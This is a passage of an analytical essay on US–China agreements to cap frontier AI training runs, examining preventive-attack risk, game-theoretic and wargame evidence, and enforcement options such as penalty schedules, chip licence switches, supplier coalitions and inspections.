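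A secret training run could have a similar effect. Without an agreed limit on training, the run might look like ordinary competition. But if the leader had promised not to carry it out, the lagging state could reasonably take it as evidence that the leader wanted to dominate, even if the leader only feared that someone else would cheat first.

Powell also writes that a state may prefer to attack if maintaining enough forces to deter a rival over the long term would cost more than the expected cost of eliminating the threat. In an AI race without limits, a lagging state might have to spend more every year on data centres, cyber defences and protected nuclear forces. A working limit could reduce that spending and so weaken this reason to attack. But if the lagging state had used the pause to cut its defences, it would be less prepared for a breach.

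A limit would also make the balance of power easier to judge. Rendall and colleagues note that states can't count AI as they count planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two rivals in a race might each believe they could win a war. Inspectors could at least narrow the disagreement about training.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, considers whether the ambiguous period before AGI might be more dangerous than the race itself. In one paper, political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could increase stability by bringing clarity. On that view, a training limit could prolong the most dangerous period. But faster development would also leave governments less time to prepare for what they learned, and the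 clarity might come too late to prevent an attack.

### What do RAND's games and exercises add?

Several RAND researchers have studied the race to AGI without assuming any limit on training. Their results help with the comparison because they describe the situation that a limit would replace.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two identical countries that each choose between normal development and faster development with less attention to safety. Neither knows what the other will choose, and exactly one of them develops AGI first. That country gets a payoff A. The other gets a payoff B, which is also positive because the second country can adopt the technology later.

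In the model, both countries tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risks of haste. If the risks seem greater, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Since the two countries are identical, the model can't show the effect of a compute gap.

A state with little hope of winning a race may be more interested in slowing its rival than in accelerating. For example, if accelerating raised a lagging state's chance of being first from 5% to only 8%, the state would gain just 3% of the difference between A and B, which is little reward for taking more risks with safety. If sabotaging the leader could raise the chance to 20%, the state would gain five times as much, before subtracting any harm from retaliation.

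Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models sabotage as a move in a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, the two countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" produced by AI breakthroughs, and each addition makes the situation less stable.

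The effect of repeated play is surprising because the prospect of future punishment usually makes cooperation easier. But repetition may not help if one breakthrough could leave the loser unable to punish anyone. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's game when he adds shared dangers, such as losing control of AI or letting dangerous systems spread.

Root's game suggests that an open race may already involve sabotage, so a limit would not necessarily introduce it. But the result follows from payoffs he chose, and it can't show how often real governments would attack.

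RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of an exercise called "Two Moonshots", in which participants discussed how the United States should respond if China might reach AGI first. Those who expected a lasting first-mover advantage gave more serious thought to options that could help American AI development but might undermine stability. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last.

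Six discussions are too few for a reliable estimate, and the participants were advising the country that leads in compute. Still, the exercise suggests that expectations about AI can matter more than the measured gap. A state far behind in chips might remain calm if it expected little from superintelligence, while a leader with seven times as much compute might panic about losing its advantage.

### How likely do researchers think a preventive attack is?

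Hendrycks and his co-authors, who proposed MAIM, are the most alarmed. In a passage Mazarr quotes, they say that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities." If they are right, a lagging state will try to disable a threatening project whether or not there is a training limit, and a breach would mainly affect when it tries.

Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme of the debate and Burdette and his colleagues at the other. Patell and Guest themselves think foreign governments could be tempted to attack if they believed an American breakthrough threatened their countries' survival, even if the technology could never give the United States that much of an advantage.

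Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis to stop the Soviet Union from gaining an advantage. They consider an attack especially likely if a rival's AI systems were evidently improving themselves very quickly. Tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories could also turn an AI dispute into a military crisis.

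Mazarr reports that most accounts of official thinking in China give no sign that officials see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. Chinese experts tend to see AI competition as gradual. They think that using AI throughout the economy matters as much as having the best model, and that open models can win influence abroad even if they are less powerful. A government that thinks this way would probably treat one forbidden training run as a serious offence but not as a reason for war.

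That could change quickly. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound breakthrough might make one or both countries fear strategic defeat. A training limit might encourage that fear, because to negotiate one, both governments would have to persuade their own officials that models above the cap could be extremely dangerous. If one country then trained such a model, the other could hardly dismiss it as just another product.

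The AI research newsletter Import AI raises a similar problem in discussing *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the working paper by Burdette and Demelash. If belief in powerful AI makes leaders more willing to attack, experts who explain the technology to them may increase the danger. But keeping governments ignorant would make it harder to agree on any limit, and they might learn the same things later, during a crisis.

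### Do people escalate from one field to another?

Experiments offer some evidence on whether people respond to the damage an attack does or to the means used. If only the damage mattered, a cyberattack that disabled a power station would provoke the same response as a bomb that did so.

Surveys of the American public by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider suggest that the means of attack affects support for retaliation. Kreps and Schneider compared reactions to cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks. Respondents were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack, even when they thought its effects were comparable to those of an attack by other means. The Hoover Institution (2019) lists this work among the main experimental evidence on cyber escalation.

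This makes covert sabotage look less risky and more tempting to a lagging state, because the leading state's public might not demand a military response. But public opinion is only one influence on a government, which might react more strongly than its voters if it lost a data centre worth many billions of dollars or a model it considered vital to national security.

The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) draws on simulations and surveys to conclude that cyber operations have tended to give great powers a way to respond without moving to a more violent conflict. Wider research on cyber conflict has mostly found the same. But the operations studied were mainly espionage, disruption and political interference, and few threatened something that a great power regarded as the key to its future.

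*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) came closer to such stakes with a 580-player wargame about a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the other side's nuclear command system and whether its own system was similarly vulnerable.

Teams that trusted their cyber weapon tended to plan more aggressive attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. This confidence was a greater danger than players' fear for their own command system, which did not make them rush to use nuclear weapons. But weaknesses in a team's own system did encourage players to automate the launch decision or let lower-level commanders make it.

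The wargame is evidence against the simplest version of the argument that fear makes weak states strike first. It is also another reason to watch the leading state, since better AI could make it overconfident about its cyber weapons. A lagging state could be dangerously confident too, if it believed that one secret operation would reliably stop the forbidden run.

None of these studies tested how states respond to a broken training limit. Their players and respondents were reacting to an attack or an open crisis, while a state that discovered a forbidden training run would have suffered no immediate damage. An experiment could examine the compute gap by giving some players enough compute to match a breach and others too little. It could also tell half of each group that the two countries had signed a limit, and the other half that they had not. Comparing the four groups would test whether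 a lack of compute makes players more likely to escalate, and whether a signed limit changes their response.

Even a good experiment would leave some doubt about real governments. *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability Cyber and Nuclear Risks* (2026), in Texas National Security Review, reports little data on how cyber and nuclear risks interact and warns that comparisons with Pearl Harbor or 11 September can draw attention to worst cases or unlikely events. Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* found no experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. The reassuring record of cyber conflict may therefore be a poor guide to sabotage between the United States and China after a breach.

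### Why might a weaker state accept the breach?

Fear of retaliation may be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose a strike carried a 5% chance of nuclear war, and the lagging state thought such a war would be five times as bad as losing the entire stake. That risk alone would be an expected loss of 0.25 of the stake, as much as the total loss from attacking in the example above. If the state put the chance of nuclear war at 10%, the expected loss would be 0.5 and no attack could be worthwhile, even if the state was certain of the breach and of its own success.

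The lagging state may also doubt that the leader's new system will be decisive. Patell and Guest write that it might question whether AI can give any country a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If a government thought each of these 60% likely given the ones before it, it would put the chance of all three at about 22%.

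In the worked example, such doubts have the same effect as doubts about the breach. Suppose the lagging state is 95% sure that the leader has cheated but only 70% sure that the system would be decisive, and that the lagging state would keep its 0.4 unless it faced a decisive breach. The chance of a decisive breach is then about 67%, well below the 83% at which attacking becomes the better choice.

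There are good reasons for such doubt. Fearon argues in RAND's collection that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents in ways even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues write that policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Such ignorance would make a preventive attack less likely, but could also make governments careless about the technology's dangers.

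A state that expects to catch up has less reason to attack. Suppose the leader's system would reduce the lagging state's share from 0.4 to 0.1 for two years out of ten, after which it would recover. Its average share would be 0.34, more than twice what it would get by attacking. With these numbers, the leader's advantage would have to last more than eight of the ten years for attacking to give the lagging state a larger average share. Chinese models have usually been less than a year behind American ones, so China's government might expect to recover fairly soon. But it would have to believe that the leader would not do anything irreversible in the meantime.

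The lagging state might even gain from the forbidden system. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the country that comes second still benefits from adopting AGI. If the leader sold access to its system or used it to develop medicines for sale abroad, the lagging state might resent the breach but prefer those benefits to a conflict. The leader could encourage restraint by offering access early, although it could later withdraw the offer.

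A government that accepted the breach could still protest, prepare its own models for wider use, improve its defences and refuse to sign the next agreement. It might also conceal that it had discovered the breach, because revealing this would expose its intelligence sources and create pressure at home for a response it could not carry out.

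## Can an agreement give the weaker side a workable response?

To spare the weaker side a choice between accepting a breach and attacking, negotiators would have to include a response that it could carry out with the compute it has. Researchers who draft such agreements have so far given much more attention to catching a violator than to what happens afterward.

### What the drafts provide after a violation

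MIRI has published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as initial members, would govern the agreement.

A state that suspects a violation complains to the other party, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can order an inspection. If it then finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres.

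But the council works by consensus. If the accused state is China or the United States, it could apparently block both the inspection and the finding.

A party may also take Protective Actions on its own as a last resort. Except in an emergency, it should first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the council reviews it afterwards. A council member that attacked without good reason could presumably block that review too.

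None of the listed measures allows the wronged state to train above the cap. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence would threaten everyone regardless of who built it, so a response in kind would defeat the treaty's purpose. Having fewer chips therefore wouldn't reduce a lagging state's legal options, but it would still need cyber skills, missiles or trade leverage to use them. Few governments would rely on a promise of no retaliation after destroying billions of dollars' worth of American chips.

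The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a scenario rather than a treaty text. In the group's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this delay rather than predicting it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the central idea as a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries develop AI slowly.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half a deal. The plan explains in detail how governments would see all use of compute, and how the United States and China could each destroy the other's compute if willing to lose their own. But according to the critique, it contains no decision procedures. If that is right, a government that discovered a minor violation could impose an enormous penalty but would have no agreed way to settle on a smaller one.

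Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the technical measures in eight proposals. Six include inspections of suspected sites, and four include switches for disabling chips. Their own analysis stops at the detection of a violation. They leave open what should trigger a response and what would make that response a deterrent.

The omission may be easier to correct than other failures. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists weak deterrence and enforcement as one way governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, but classes it as reversible. He considers the development of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

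### Penalties agreed in advance

The parties could agree on a schedule of non-AI penalties for exceeding the training cap. A run of up to twice the cap might lead to extra inspections, and one between two and ten times the cap might lead to a fixed tariff. For a larger run, the wronged state could stop mineral deliveries and collect a large payment.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) suggests something similar for a looser agreement, under which the United States and China would declare and monitor their largest training runs without capping them. The two countries would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach. The consequences could include enhanced inspection and the suspension of each other's market access.

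A fixed schedule would spare the wronged state an argument over how much lost trade is proportionate to an extra 10^27 FLOP. It would also need a trigger that the accused state could not block, like the one in the Iran nuclear deal. If a party to that deal complained of serious non-performance, UN sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that vote, but none could use its veto to stop them from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025.

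MIRI's council could work the same way, with penalties starting on a set date unless both members agreed to cancel them. Inspectors would probably have to confirm the evidence first, because otherwise a state could trigger penalties with a false accusation.

Economists have studied when a threat in one field can support a promise in another. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston considered firms that meet in several markets and want to keep prices high in all of them. If cheating in one market starts a price war everywhere, a firm that cheats at all will cheat everywhere at once. So the firms' understanding holds if the total gain from cheating is no greater than the total later loss:

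g₁ + g₂ ≤ L₁ + L₂.

Here g is the gain from cheating in a market and L is the later loss there. Without the link, preventing cheating requires g ≤ L in each market separately. If the markets and the firms are identical, linking doubles both sides of the inequality, so it doesn't help prevent cheating. Linking helps if one market has slack, meaning that the later loss there is larger than needed to prevent cheating.

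The repeated prisoner's dilemma between a leader and a lagging state can show the effect. As before, T is 5 and R is 3, but the leader's P is now 2.75 because it does almost as well after the agreement collapses. If each round is worth 0.8 of the one before, the same loss in every later round adds up to four times the loss in one round. If the leader breaks the training limit, it gains 2 at once and loses 1 later (4 × 0.25). Suppose it also has a trade agreement with the lagging state, and cheating on that agreement would gain it 1 at once and lose it 3 later.

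| Agreement | Leader's gain from cheating | Later loss | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit alone | 2 | 1 | No |
| Trade agreement alone | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Both, linked | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Two such training limits, linked | 4 | 2 | No |

The slack in trade makes up for the weak threat in AI. But the later losses matter only if the leader still needs the lagging state. Suppose there is a chance q that the breach is a successful breakout, after which the leader no longer cares about trade or retaliation. The expected loss is then 4(1 − q), which falls below the gain of 3 once q is above 25%. A successful breakout would probably be worth more than 3, which would lower that threshold. If the leader were certain of success, linking more agreements would not deter it.

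Linking can also destroy an agreement that was working. If the gain from breaking the training limit were 4 instead of 2, the total gain from breaking both agreements would be 5, more than the loss of 4, and the leader would break both. If the governments had kept the agreements separate, the trade agreement would have survived.

The main objection to a penalty schedule is that the wronged state still has to carry it out. China would lose export income by stopping its mineral deliveries, and once the leader had its new model, both governments might prefer to go on trading. Governments could reduce this problem by depositing money with a bank in a neutral country, which would pay it out as soon as inspectors confirmed a breach. The deposit would have to be very large to matter to a government that expected to dominate AI.

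### Chips the other side can switch off

A penalty could also apply directly to the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares fining a data centre after a violation to collecting back taxes, and using a chip licence to block the forbidden run to withholding tax before the worker gets paid.

Scher and colleagues mention several ways for rivals to hold such power over each other. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's large clusters. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Or countries could put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it. They discuss these options as barriers to leaving the treaty and leave them out of the draft, but the same options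 could also serve as answers to a breach.

Suppose the chips needed both governments' approval every 30 days and the hypothetical 116-day run began just after a renewal. If the lagging state discovered the run on day 40 and refused the next renewal, the chips would stop on day 60, with a little over half the work done. The lagging state could do this without comparable chips of its own and without breaking into anything.

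Unlike an exchange of strikes, a mutual off switch would also remove the leader's numerical advantage, at least among registered chips. If each side turned off all of the other's chips, neither could train anything.

Placing chips abroad has a weaker effect unless the share is very large. A leader with half of its chips in third countries could still finish the 116-day run at home in 232 days if the hosts cut off its access to them. It would have to place six sevenths of its chips abroad to be left with no more than the lagging state has.

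The main objection is that a government could use this power for purposes other than answering a breach. China might shut down American data centres during a crisis over Taiwan, when nobody had broken the training limit. A hacker who gained control of the switch could do the same. If each government feared that the other was about to shut down its data centres, both would have a reason to act first. Hospitals, banks and armed forces could lose services they need every day.

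Negotiators could limit the damage by covering only the largest training clusters, or by requiring a neutral country to agree before anyone refused a licence. Both sides would then pressure the neutral country, and its deliberations would use up part of the response window.

The technology isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues expect that chip owners could exploit security flaws to get around remote monitoring on current hardware, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their hardware measures need more research. If a state hid chips from inspectors, those chips would have no switch for its rival to use.

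### Unequal limits and shared access

The parties could instead give the lagging state enough compute to answer in kind. Suppose it must finish a matching run within 12 months of the start of the breach and needs 90 days to detect the breach and prepare. That leaves 275 days for a run that the leader completes in 116 days on five million chips. The lagging state would need about 2.1 million chips, about three times the roughly 714,000 it has.

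The leader could sell the lagging state the 1.4 million chips it lacks, or the agreement could cap each country's total stock of chips. Capping every country at the lagging state's level would require the leader to give up six sevenths of its stock.

Governments have occasionally accepted such unequal sacrifices. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, leaving both with none in the banned range. But the treaty also removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. An AI leader would gain much less security from limiting a rival that already had few chips.

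The leader would also have less time to respond if a better-equipped rival cheated first, and more reason to cheat itself, as in the calculation where complying left it with only half of the control. The remedy strengthens the threat against the leader but makes the agreement less attractive to it, and the leader is the state most able to break the agreement.

Access to AI would be easier to offer. Scher and colleagues would let members run existing AI systems under supervision and deny that right to states outside the treaty. They also suggest offering access to AI infrastructure as an incentive to join. A lagging state could then use AI in medicine, industry and research without training a frontier model.

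The leader can cut off access to its models or rented chips whenever it chooses, so this access gives the lagging state more reason to comply but no way to respond to a breach. Chips on the lagging state's own territory would give it a way to respond, but if the agreement collapsed, the leader would have helped to equip its rival. Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which the leader shares older discoveries, falls between these two options because the leader cannot take back knowledge it has already shared.

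### A coalition that includes the chip suppliers

A lagging state with little leverage of its own could rely on other countries' leverage. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could promise to stop supplying any party that inspectors found in serious breach. The wronged state would not have to threaten anyone, and a leading state that committed such a breach would lose more than one supplier.

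Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is concentrated enough for governments to halt the production of new AI chips if necessary. TSMC makes the processors, and no other company can yet match its scale in the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten want to use this concentration to keep new chips in monitored data centres. A coalition could also use it to penalise a breach.

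Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, largely in line with American controls on China, which showed that suppliers can act together. The main objection is that they acted with the United States, which protects them, and would find it far harder to act against it. A coalition might therefore deter a Chinese breach much better than an American one. Russia has the most to gain from such a guarantee because it has almost no influence over chip production, but few of these governments would want to bear heavy losses on its behalf.

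Members could share the losses through a common fund, so that South Korea would not bear them alone when it gave up memory exports for everyone's security. The fund would not protect South Korea against American retaliation in other fields.

The coalition would also have to decide who votes. The export controls in MIRI's draft mainly target states outside the agreement, and the two governments on the council could both be violators. Scher and colleagues would let the council add members, such as states with specific leverage over AI development. But every new member would get a veto, so adding the Netherlands or South Korea would make a penalty harder to approve unless the council stopped requiring consensus.

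Taiwan is a separate problem because China claims the island and would be unlikely to accept it as an equal party. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan allows nuclear inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement could bring TSMC's factories under the agreement. Getting China to accept Taiwan's right to penalise it would be much harder.

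The coalition's threatened embargo would matter most to a leader that planned several forbidden runs and needed new chips for the later ones.

### Earlier detection and consultation

The weaker side can make do with less drastic responses if it learns of the breach early. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists steps a verifier could take when the evidence is ambiguous. The verifier could ask for clarification, investigate a particular site, or demand more intrusive checks there. If doubts remained, it could demand a temporary pause of the suspect cluster or impose partial penalties. These steps could let an honest state clear up a mistake before anyone did serious harm.

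Speed still matters a great deal. Suppose inspectors notice missing chip-hours on day 14 of the hypothetical run. The leader takes its full five days to reply, the parties take two more to agree on an inspection, access takes another day and the inspection lasts a week. If the chips stop when the inspection ends on day 29, a quarter of the run is complete and the leader has used 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is five times the cap and more than the 3 × 10^27 FLOP that the lagging state could manage in a useful time.

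On five million chips, the run would pass the cap on its sixth day, before inspectors had noticed anything. Consultation can therefore limit the size of such a breach but can't prevent one.

The parties would do better to require approval before training starts. In MIRI's draft, anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must report it first, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. An undeclared run then violates the agreement well before it reaches the cap. Daley also recommends checks during training, because detecting a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning.

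Barnett explains why stopping a training run early is so important. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Its owner can also copy it like any other software, so if an agreement required deletion as a penalty, other states might never be able to confirm that every copy was gone.

Hidden data centres are less dangerous under a high cap than under a low one. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can usually find a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents if it isn't concealed, but they cannot rule out deliberately hidden ones with 10,000 to 100,000. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 of these chips would take almost eight years to reach a cap of 10^27 FLOP. They would reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 in about three days, before the accused state's deadline for an explanation. A run that small would probably not be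 decisive unless better algorithms had made training much more efficient.

The main objection to faster and closer monitoring is that it could enable espionage. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. More inspections would have given better assurance, but also more opportunities to spy. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections.

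Daley expects the problem to be worse for AI. Records that show whether a laboratory kept to the limit could also reveal how often it runs experiments, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres do military work. Better AI tools would help inspectors find a forbidden run, but would also extract more secrets from the same records. The monitored state might respond by releasing less data, which would make its rival more suspicious and lead it to ask for more access.

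He therefore wants monitoring systems that reveal as little as possible beyond whether the inspected state is complying, and that let that state check what inspectors collected. Researchers have tested ways to limit leaks of other information in a few narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that these methods would work against a hostile government.

### Why would a leader accept any of this?

Suppose the United States is far ahead and China believes an American company is close to superintelligence. China threatens war unless its inspectors can watch the largest American data centres. The United States agrees to let them in and, in return, can occasionally visit a few Chinese sites. The monitoring is mostly one-sided because a Chinese breakout would take much longer.

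The United States could continue developing AI under this arrangement, which would warn China of a breakout without capping American training. Its main gain would be avoiding a conflict. In the earlier bargaining example, the leader ended up with 0.9 of everything in dispute if its rival accepted the new system, and 0.35 if they fought. Suppose monitoring would leave it with 0.8, because China would have time to adapt, and leaked secrets would cost another 0.05. If t is the chance that China would carry out its threat, accepting the inspectors is better when

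0.75 > 0.9(1 − t) + 0.35t.

This requires t to be above about 27%. If the war might turn nuclear and leave the United States with −5, a loss of five times the whole stake, t would only need to exceed 2.5%.

The United States might still refuse because it expected further demands. If it thought it would have to make three concessions of the same size, it would end up with 0.45, and giving in would make sense only if t were above 82%. It might also think China was bluffing, because in the same example China gained only 0.05 by attacking instead of accepting the breach, and only if it was sure of both the breach and its own success.

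Monitoring would have other drawbacks for the leader. Inspectors could learn which buildings and power lines to attack, while most of China's projects remained hidden. An American president would have to explain why the United States had given in to a threat and let foreign officials into its most valuable laboratories.

The precedents are discouraging too. States that submit to one-sided inspections have usually been the weaker party, as Iraq was after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's failure to cooperate led the United States and Britain to bomb it in 1998.

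China would not get a complete solution either. Its inspectors could correct a false alarm, which would remove one cause of war. But if they found a real breakout, China's only response would still be the military threat it had used to get them admitted. It would know more and have more time, but it would need something like a chip licence to stop the run without fighting.

The leading state has better reasons to agree if it fears its own technology. Barnett points out that a state which slows its AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals, so restraint will last only if rivals monitor one another. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information and impose costs on industry. They think the treaty is still worthwhile because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They also concede that in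 2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree.

Giving China some control over American chips would also make an American promise of restraint easier to believe, and so weaken China's reason to attack before a breakthrough.

Daley thinks governments are most likely to accept monitoring when neither expects a lead to last. A leader that expects a decisive and durable advantage would lose part of it by giving warning, so it has little incentive to take part. Negotiators would therefore have a better chance of reaching an agreement before either government is convinced it is about to win.

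The remedies also differ greatly in how much they would burden a leader that keeps its word. Unequal limits would hold it back every year, whereas a penalty schedule would do it little harm if accusations were accurate. A licence covering only the largest training clusters would be riskier for the leader than a penalty schedule, but less risky than a switch for every data centre in the country. If the leader rejected even this narrow licence, China might conclude that the leader wanted to keep a breakout possible, although fear of sabotage would be reason enough to refuse.
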